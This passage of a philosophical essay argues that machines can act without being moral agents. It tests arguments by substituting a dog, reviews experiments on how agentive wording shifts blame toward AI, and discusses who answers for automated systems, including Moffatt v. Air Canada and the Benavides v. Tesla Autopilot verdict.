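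Two other passages support the charge better. Véliz complains that people describe automated systems in language that seems appropriate only for moral agents, such as Robert Sparrow's remark that automated weapons can "choose their own targets". But a hawk chooses which mouse to kill, and nobody concludes that the hawk is a moral agent. Véliz also cites Coeckelbergh as someone who explicitly believes that machines can be moral agents, because he wrote that all agency is transferred to a self-driving car. Coeckelbergh may have meant moral agency, since his article was about responsibility, but the words she quotes mention only agency.

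In both passages Véliz treats a claim about acting as a claim about moral agency. The charge is therefore partly correct, though the evidence that Symons and Abumusab give does not establish it. Her main argument is unaffected, because it concludes only that algorithms are not moral agents. She ends by calling them "nothing but tools", which is fair if she means that people must answer for what algorithms do. But it does not follow that algorithms do not act, since a farmer must answer for a sheepdog that certainly acts.

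Symons and Abumusab accept that Brey distinguishes agency from moral agency, but they object to his threshold for agency. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) defines agents much as Himma does, by the intentional states that cause their actions. For Brey, a moral agent is an agent whose intentional states and actions are guided by moral considerations. For example, someone acts as a moral agent when they find a wallet and take it to the police because they judge that it would be right to hand it in.

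None of this puts a moral condition into the definition of agency. But Brey also thinks we should judge concepts by their usefulness, and one of his two reasons for keeping "agent" narrow is moral. He is arguing against philosophers who count ordinary artifacts as agents, such as Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson. They held that a speed bump is an agent because its designer meant it to slow cars, but a pothole that slows them just as well is not. Brey replies that human beings are special and valuable partly because they form beliefs and desires and choose to act on them. He argues that if we also call screwdrivers agents, we damage our moral image of human beings.

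Brey's concern about our self-image is a poor reason for choosing a definition of agency, because whether a machine acts should not depend on whether saying so would be bad for that self-image. The damage is also doubtful. Dogs seem to have beliefs and desires too, and we don't think less of people because of it. Brey's other reason is much better. Explaining an event by someone's reasons tells us something that a list of causes would not, and we miss this difference if we count everything with a function as an agent.

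Brey avoids the second error because he leaves room for a machine that acts but does not deserve blame. He allows that intelligent programs and robots have "intentional states of some sort" and that some may come to deliberate about moral questions. He thinks they cannot be morally responsible because they lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain, and he suggests calling the most advanced ones "quasi-moral agents". A speed bump is only a "moral factor", his term for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome.

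### Putting a dog in the machine's place

We can catch many of these mistakes by taking an argument that a machine is not an agent and replacing the machine with a dog, while keeping the conditions the same. If the argument now implies that the dog does not act, at least one condition is too demanding, and it may be a moral one. Dogs are useful for this check because most people agree that they act but are not moral agents.

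Suppose someone argues that a car is not an agent because it cannot understand that hurting people is wrong. A dog cannot understand this either, so the argument would also show that dogs are not agents. Arguing that the car is not an agent because it has no desires avoids this problem, since dogs have desires. That argument might still be bad, but it does not confuse agency with moral agency.

If an argument excludes the dog, we still have to find out which condition excludes it. Baker's argument may exclude dogs because they cannot think of themselves in the first person, which has nothing to do with morality. Véliz's remark about weapons fails the check because of a moral condition. If only moral agents can choose their targets, a dog cannot choose which sheep to chase. The result for Brey is unclear because he adds that actions depend on "rational thought and self-interested judgments".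 If this requires little more than a desire and a belief about where the water is, a dog that drinks because it is thirsty passes.

We can then repeat the check with a company, which has no feelings of its own but signs contracts, sues its competitors and changes its prices. Himma's claim that agency presupposes consciousness does not exclude dogs, which are alive and have feelings, but it seems to exclude the company.

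Himma could reply that only the people in a company act. But a company can do something that most of its decision-makers oppose. Suppose a board of three has agreed to launch a product if a majority thinks it is safe and a majority thinks it will be profitable.

| | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

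The company launches the product, although two of the three directors think it should not. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's attitudes are not simply those of most of its members. Himma could still say that the directors acted when they adopted the procedure and when they voted. That position is reasonable and involves no confusion about morality. The company is a less decisive test than the dog because people disagree about whether companies act at all.

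The dog also helps test arguments in the other direction, from agency to blame. If a software agent is to blame for deleting a customer's files because it chose to delete them, then a dog that chose to chew a shoe is to blame for chewing it. If a car is responsible for what it does because it drives unsupervised, then a stray dog is responsible for what it does too. Anyone who blames the machine but not the dog needs to explain what else about the machine makes it blameworthy.

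### Can agency and moral agency come apart?

All of this assumes that something can be an agent without being a moral agent. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, argues that for human beings the two are inseparable. Her view is a form of constitutivism, which holds that some norms apply to us because they are part of what it is to act. She compares these norms to the standards for a house. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house because houses are for shelter, and nobody needs a further reason to judge it by that standard. She thinks an action can be defective as an action in the same way.

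Berdini (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, identifies the function of action on this view as "self-constitution": people make themselves into unified agents by acting. We can reconstruct the route from there to morality as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it.
2. If they simply went along with whichever desire was strongest, the desire would move them, and they would be only the place where this happened.
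3. To act, they must therefore choose on the basis of a principle, one that they would also apply in other similar cases.
4. Reasons are public, so a principle gives one person a reason only if other people could share it.
5. Therefore, anyone who acts in this way is committed to principles that everyone could share, which are the principles of morality.

If this is right, some of the apparent errors are not mistakes. The definition of human agency would need a moral condition, and if morality did not apply to something, we could infer that it was not this kind of agent.

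The fourth step is the most doubtful. G. A. Cohen objected that a member of the Mafia can live by a strict code of honour, and step back from his desires and resist them for the sake of the code. He seems to act on a principle, but not a moral one. Korsgaard thinks that if he reflected far enough, he would see that he must value other people's humanity as well as his own. Even if she is right, he acts before he has reflected that far.

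Berdini raises a different problem. She argues that what she calls disorders of agency are genuine examples of agency that Korsgaard's norms do not account for. She draws on the philosopher Hanna Pickard's clinical model of "responsibility without blame", in which clinicians hold patients responsible for harmful behaviour without blaming them for it. Berdini keeps Korsgaard's idea that agents must be able to answer to one another, but denies that all norms of agency are moral. She also distinguishes answering for an action from deserving moral blame for it.

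David Enoch's reply, in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), is meant to work even if Korsgaard is right about what agency involves. A sceptic can say that he does not care whether he is an agent. He is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim of constituting himself. Unless he has a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, the norms of agency give him no reason to do anything. Similarly, trying to checkmate the opponent may be part of playing chess, but that gives a reason to attack the king only to someone who has a reason to play.

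Constitutivists answer that we can give up chess but not agency, since even asking whether to be an agent takes agency. Enoch replies that we might be unable to leave a game and still have no reason to play it well. His reply seems correct, but it concerns whether agency can give us reasons to be moral, and it does not show that an agent could exist without being subject to moral norms.

The shmagent is still useful for thinking about machines. If such a being is possible, we can imagine a machine that pursues goals, compares plans and revises them when they fail, with no commitment to morality. Korsgaard could refuse to call it an agent in her sense. But we would still want to know whether it did something or something merely happened in it, and whether it deserved blame, which are the same two questions in different words.

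Korsgaard also accepts that other animals act. On her view, their instincts guide them, whereas human beings have to choose their principles. So the dog is still an agent but not a moral agent, and the check still works. At most, her argument shows that agents that reflect on their reasons must also be moral agents. It would not apply to a thermostat or a maze program, but it might apply to a software agent that could really reflect on its goals and ask whether to pursue them.

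### Does calling a system an agent shift blame?

Confusing the two questions could also have practical effects. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that phrases like "AI makes a decision" can hide people's choices about data, objectives and how to use the system. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may excuse a harmful outcome by saying "the system decided". Several experiments have tested whether wording has this effect.

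*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) begins with a portrait that Christie's advertised as the work of an algorithm and sold for $432,500 in 2018. The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image. Robbie Barrat, an artist whose code Obvious had apparently adapted, received nothing.

In their first experiment, participants read about a similar artwork and rated how human-like the AI seemed. Those who gave it above-average ratings also assigned it more responsibility, with a mean score of 4.75 compared with 3.03 for the others. This was only a correlation, so in a second experiment Epstein and colleagues varied the description. Some participants read about a tool that an artist used, and others read about an AI artist. The second group assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created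 the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. When they divided money among the people involved, they also gave the technologist more and the artist less.

The new description therefore moved some responsibility from the person who used the AI to the person who made it, rather than reducing it for everyone. However, the experiment cannot show that the word "agent" caused this shift, because the description also made the AI seem more like a person.

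In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) changed the wording more subtly. Their 122 participants, recruited from university classes, read about "Dr. A.I.", a program that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. One person died. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The program's average responsibility ratings were almost identical, at 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100. But Petersen and Almor found that participants who knew little about AI held the program more responsible in the first version.

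The result for the company is harder to interpret. The statistical model indicates that the company received less responsibility when the wording made the program an agent, but its average rating was slightly higher in that version (72.1 against 69.3). This is weak evidence that companies can escape blame by describing their products as agents.

Managers who use AI at work might react differently from students reading a story. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave human resources and finance managers five documents with deliberate errors in them. The documents were the same for everyone, but the label varied: an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee had supposedly produced them. According to a March 2026 draft, the label made no significant difference on average to who the managers held accountable or how many errors they found. (HRD's *The hidden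 cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a version of the paper came out in July.)

The draft does report an effect among the 23% of the 1,261 surveyed managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. When the label was "AI employee" rather than "AI tool", these managers assigned about 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. They also caught 16% fewer errors and asked for further review 44% more often. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the labels probably caused these differences. But organisations decided for themselves whether to list AI on their charts. Those that did were larger and more enthusiastic about AI, which could be why their managers took the label more seriously.

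How much responsibility people assign to a system seems to depend more on what it does than on what they call it. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* describes an experiment in which the AI's part in a legal decision was small, moderate or large. On a seven-point scale, the AI's average responsibility rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76 between the small and large roles, while the human's fell from 5.56 to 3.87. This shift may be justified, since a person who had less control over a decision may be less responsible for it. But it would be a mistake to shift responsibility because of a label when the work and people's control over it had not changed.

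People blamed the machine more than the person behind it in the bank-hacking case, but they do not always do so. In the experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never put more blame on property that could act than on its owner. One possible reason is that the user in the bank-hacking case had asked only for money and not suggested anything wrong.

Blaming a machine can also affect people who had nothing to do with building it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked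 the jurors to divide it again. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim, rather than to the company, in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

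## Who answers for artifacts that act but are not moral agents

When Nguyen and colleagues told their jurors that an AI system cannot bear fault, the jurors had to decide who should take its share of the fault. We face a similar choice whenever something acts and we cannot blame it. A farmer answers for a sheepdog that escapes and kills a neighbour's lambs. It is harder to say who answers for a machine, because a user, a developer and a company may all have influenced what happened.

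### What an account has to settle

An account of artifacts that act without being moral agents should answer four questions:

1. Which events are the artifact's own acts, and which are breakdowns or somebody else's acts?
2. By what standards can we judge those acts without blaming the artifact?
3. Which people or companies answer for them, and why?
4. What would make the artifact a moral agent?

Suppose a user tells a software agent to free up space on her computer, and it deletes the only copies of her family photographs. If the software agent meets the threshold we have adopted, choosing those files was its own act, whereas a disk failure that destroyed the same photographs would not have been an act. We can call the deletion bad work by comparing it with what a competent technician would have done, just as a trainer can fail a guide dog without thinking it deserves blame. Floridi and Sanders's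 accountability without responsibility is a standard of this kind. We then need a reason to make the user, the developer or the seller answer for the loss, and being closest to the computer is not a reason by itself. We also need to address whether a machine could ever answer for itself, because otherwise the account would rest on an unproved assumption that none could.

### Moor and Johnson

James Moor's "The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics" (2006) distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has ethical consequences, such as the robot jockeys that replaced young boys in camel races in Qatar. An implicit ethical agent has its developers' ethics built into its design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of a cash machine, which has strong security so that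 nobody can empty another person's account. An explicit ethical agent uses an ethical model to work out what would be right. A full ethical agent can make ethical judgements and justify them, as an ordinary adult can.

Moor's classification suggests standards for judging machines without blaming them. We can ask whether the robot camel jockeys left the boys they replaced better off, or whether a cash machine is secure. The classification also describes what a machine would need to become a full ethical agent. But it does not identify which acts are a machine's own, since a wristwatch can have an ethical impact without doing anything. It also does not settle who answers for those acts. If a hospital program applies an ethical model and gives the last bed to the wrong patient, we still need to know who chose the model and who decided to rely on it. Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who want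 engineers to build moral reasoning into machines, acknowledge that concentrating on the machine alone could make responsibility more confusing.

In "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" (2006), Deborah Johnson denies that computers are moral agents because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they have no mental states and no purposes that come from a freedom to act. They have a kind of intentionality, but it consists in functions that people gave them. Johnson therefore thinks we should evaluate the designer, the artifact and the user together, since all three are at work when someone acts with a computer. She argues against Floridi and Sanders that treating the machine as an independent moral agent delays asking who has to repair it and make amends.

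This works well for the cash machine, which does roughly what its designers and the bank want. It works less well for the photographs, because neither the user nor the developers wanted the software agent to delete them. Johnson could answer that it was still performing a function they had given it, so they have to answer for the result. That seems right, but it leaves out that the software compared the files and selected these ones. Someone could accept Johnson's view of responsibility and add, with List, that the selection was the software agent's own act. Its makers may still have to answer for that act, just as we say that the sheepdog chased the lambs and still ask who trained it and who left the gate open.

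### Nyholm on collaboration

Sven Nyholm's "Attributing Agency to Automated Systems" (2018) combines the two ideas. Nyholm distinguishes several kinds of agency, each within a limited domain. A basic agent pursues goals based on how it represents its surroundings. A principled agent also follows certain rules, such as traffic laws. A supervised agent follows its rules while someone who can stop it or take over watches it. A responsible agent can understand criticism of its actions and either defend or change them. Nyholm thinks an automated car can be a supervised agent but not a responsible one.

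The car acts only in collaboration with people, so we also need to know which of them are responsible. Nyholm asks who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, and who best understands how it will behave.

Nyholm thus addresses all four of our questions, though his only standards for judging the car are the rules it is supposed to follow. But his tests can pick out different people. The owner of the photographs started the software agent, could have stopped it and had set its task, but the developer understood it far better than she did. Both are candidates under Nyholm's tests, which provide no way to weigh one against the other.

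### Behdadi and Munthe's change of question

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe, in "A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency" (2020), think the debate over whether machines can be moral agents has become confused, partly because the two sides use the same words for different things. They propose asking instead how far machines should enter practices whose participants we normally assume are moral agents.

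For example, an employer might let a program rank job applications but require a person to make the final decision and explain it to anyone who is rejected. Véliz and Semler could both support this rule, even though they disagree about whether a machine without feelings could be a moral agent. Employers can therefore adopt it before that disagreement is settled.

However, we often can't answer the new question sensibly without answering the old ones. If rejected applicants are entitled to a decision from someone who can recognise unfairness, we have to know whether the program can recognise it. Behdadi and Munthe's approach helps us see which capacities are worth arguing about in a given practice, but we still have to work out whether the program has them and which acts are its own.

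### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody can answer for what a machine does. We can reconstruct his argument as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they learn, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do.
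3. These machines are not moral agents, so they are not responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

Matthias called this the responsibility gap and thought we must either stop using such machines or accept that the gap exists. He was writing about machines that keep learning while they work. Most language models do not, but their developers also cannot foresee everything they will do, so the argument is relevant to software agents too.

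In a responsibility gap, nobody has done anything wrong. People sometimes confuse this with "the problem of many hands", which the Therac-25 illustrates. In the 1980s, this radiation machine massively overdosed six patients and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and inadequate investigation of earlier accidents among the causes. So many people had contributed to the accidents that investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

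#### Control over the risk

The first premise of Matthias's argument sets a higher standard of control than we normally require for responsibility. A company that puts a chatbot on its website can predict that some customers will receive false answers, even though it cannot predict which ones. The company may be responsible for taking that risk and for how it prepared for those errors.

Unpredictability is also a weaker excuse once people have experience with a technology. The Stanford entry describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm that copied itself much faster than he expected. Worms were fairly new then, and Batya Friedman asked in 1990 whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept the same excuse from a programmer today. Similarly, a developer who has read about software agents deleting files can hardly call it unpredictable when another one does.

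Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to prevent responsibility gaps through what they call meaningful human control, which has two conditions. "Tracking" requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons. Suppose a farmer's wolf alarm has learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It fails to track the farmer's reason for wanting it, because it will miss a wolf on bare ground. "Tracing" requires that we can follow the outcome back to at least one person who knew enough about the system and their own moral role to be a fair target for criticism. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace the crash back to the decision to drink.

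These conditions help people decide whether to use a machine. If nobody meets the tracing condition, a hospital or an army has a good reason not to use it. The conditions are less useful after an accident with a system that met neither, because showing that someone should have been responsible does not make anyone responsible.

#### Cases in which everyone was careful

Even if we accept all this, it would be unfair to blame anyone for some harms. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic program for years, finds that it makes fewer mistakes than its doctors, and has a doctor check every result. The program and the doctor then both miss a tumour of a kind that nobody has seen before.

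Matthias is right that such cases can occur, but they are narrower than his argument suggests. They are also closer to ordinary bad luck than they may seem, because a careful doctor working alone could have missed the same tumour. And we can ask people to answer for something without blaming them. The hospital can owe the patient an explanation, and it can pay compensation and change the program. A farmer who locked the gate properly may likewise have to pay for the lambs.

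Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford entry also discusses, contrasts liability with accountability. Once we find someone liable to pay, we may excuse everyone else. Accountability, in her sense, applies to everyone connected with the outcome and gives them a reason to prevent it from happening again. In the 1990s, she warned that people were avoiding accountability by blaming the computer, treating bugs as inevitable, and claiming ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

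People can also close a responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system he or she barely controls, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. For example, a hospital might require a doctor to check 2,000 of a system's results a day, then blame the doctor for a missed tumour.

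Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, would reject the third premise instead. He argues that we may soon face harms for which a machine is morally responsible and no human is, whether or not we could punish the machine. One of his reasons is that we cannot check whether any other human or machine has the inner states that some philosophers require of moral agents. But a requirement can be correct even if it is hard to check. Whether a killing was murder depends partly on intention, which is often hard to establish. Even if Tollon is right about some machines, someone would still have to compensate the victim and stop the machine from causing the same harm again.

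### Acts by non-persons in law

Courts and legislatures have to decide who pays without waiting for a theory of agency. They can also give something a legal status whatever its properties. A company, for example, can own property and sign contracts because the law allows it to. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) accordingly treats agency, legal agency and moral agency as separate topics.

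In earlier work, Bryson defined a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions". This makes moral agency resemble a legal status. Courts in medieval Europe tried pigs for killing children, so by this definition the pigs were moral agents. It seems better to say that the courts were mistaken. Bryson's practical point still holds, though. People choose what to build, and she sees no good reason to build machines that would compete with us for the status of moral agents.

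#### Electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted since 1999, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without human review. In ordinary law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, so an electronic agent does not qualify. The official comments on the Act treat it as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own.

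Two electronic agents can nevertheless form a binding contract. If a bakery's ordering program buys flour from a mill's sales program at three in the morning, the bakery is bound even if everyone was asleep. The Act also gives some protection to people who make mistakes when dealing with a program. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 may be able to undo the order if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they act promptly. The business that uses the program bears the consequences of not letting people correct their errors.

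The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) is a template that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law offers to national legislatures. It refers to actions that an automated system carries out, and attributes them to a person. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute these actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system to carry it out.

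An optional article covers unexpected actions by a program. Suppose a shop's pricing program offers a $2,000 laptop for $2. The buyer cannot insist on that price if the shop could not reasonably have expected the offer and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. The rule depends on what people knew and expected, so it can be applied without asking what the program believed.

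Both laws make clear who is bound by a contract, but they do not determine who is to blame for an injury. Their wording also does not show that the programs are agents in a philosopher's sense, because a legislature can use "action" as loosely as engineers use "agent".

#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page of the website correctly stated that passengers could not apply after travelling. When Air Canada refused to refund the difference, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

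Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". It held in February 2024 that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The airline had to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

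The tribunal found the chatbot's answer false, which does not imply that the chatbot was to blame, and criticized the company for carelessness. Proving that the chatbot was an agent would not have helped Air Canada much, because an employer usually answers for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. To avoid liability, the company needed to show that the chatbot could be held responsible in its place.

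### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Key Largo collision, a person and a machine both contributed to a death. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S on a two-lane road with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the speed to 45 mph on such roads, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but neither warned him about them nor braked. Autopilot switched off and displayed an alert about 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car, at 62 mph, was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

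McGee told the police he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later acknowledged that it was his job to watch the road, and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. But he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and he had often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing on Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Its manual warned drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and roads with limited access, but the software let them use it elsewhere.

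#### The division of fault

The jury gave its verdict in August 2025. McGee was not a defendant at the trial, so Tesla had to pay only its own 33% share of the compensation. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, the jury set the full compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. The shares work out as follows:

| | Parents | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
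| Full compensation | $59.00m | $70.00m | $129.00m |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.53m | $46.90m | $86.43m |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.47m | $23.10m | $42.57m |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought the total to $242.57 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause and that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019. It also argued that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation a defendant has to pay, which would cap them at about $127.7 million and reduce the total to $170.3 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

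Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a July 2026 brief supporting the company, in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the limit on punitive damages. The figures may therefore still change.

#### Judging a car without blaming it

The law already has standards for machines that cannot be guilty of anything. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a defective product. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without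 it.

The plaintiffs proposed that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the last one could have made cars brake for hazards that were not there. Its objection is partly about what standard would be fair for the car, which both sides can debate without assuming that the car deserved blame.

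Nyholm's tests partly support dividing the responsibility. McGee was supposed to supervise the car, could have stopped it and had chosen its speed. Tesla understood the software much better and could have changed where it worked. But the tests don't justify shares of 67% and 33% over, say, 50% each.

McGee does not seem to be in a moral crumple zone, because he had his foot on the accelerator and could have looked up. The case for saying he was in one would have been stronger if the jury had held him 100% responsible, because the jury would then have ignored Tesla's decisions about where Autopilot would work and what to do about drivers who misused it.

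#### What "the car acted" adds

The jury in the case of a fatal 2019 Tesla crash gave the car no share of the fault. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reported that the jury found Tesla's technology "partially to blame", which is wrong if taken literally. The verdict doesn't settle whether the car did anything.

The question has to be about particular events. Speeding was McGee's act, since he overrode the limit. On List's theory, keeping the car in its lane was a better candidate for the car's own act. The failure to brake is harder to classify. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had turned off the automatic emergency brake. If it had, McGee's override prevented the car from braking. If it had not, we should ask why the software detected the Tahoe but did not brake.

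Describing the car as an agent helps here because it separates what the car represented from what it was trying to do. This car had detected the pedestrian and the Tahoe, unlike one that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. Better detection alone might therefore not have helped, and investigators would have to look at the rules for warning and braking. But an engineer could reach the same conclusion from the car's records without calling it an agent.

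Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, doubt that there is a further fact to find. They argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another in social life, closely tied to holding one another accountable, not a property of an individual system. They also warn that companies could avoid blame by persuading the public that their models are agents. People do decide whom to hold accountable, but whether McGee's foot or the software set the speed is a fact about the car, and people who attributed the speed to the software would be mistaken.

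Their warning fits Air Canada's argument fairly well, but Tesla argued almost the reverse. Claims Journal's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025) reports that Tesla says its features are for fully attentive drivers and do not make its cars autonomous. An earlier Tesla commercial had claimed that the car was "driving itself", though there is no evidence that McGee saw it. A company can try to avoid responsibility by exaggerating what a machine does or by playing it down. In both cases we should look at what the company decided, however it describes the machine.

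Giving the car a share of the fault would have left the victims worse off. Suppose the jury had assigned it 20%, taking ten percentage points each from McGee and Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation would have fallen from $42.57 million to $29.67 million. The victims could not have collected the car's share of $25.8 million, because the car had no money.

Proof that the Model S was an agent would not be a reason to change the jury's percentages. McGee would still have taken his eyes off the road, and Tesla would still have let him use Autopilot there. Proof that the car was a moral agent might be a reason to change them, because the car could then deserve some of the blame. Even then, Tesla's share would not automatically shrink. A bus company that knowingly lets a reckless driver work an unsuitable route is at fault for that decision, however much the driver is also to blame.
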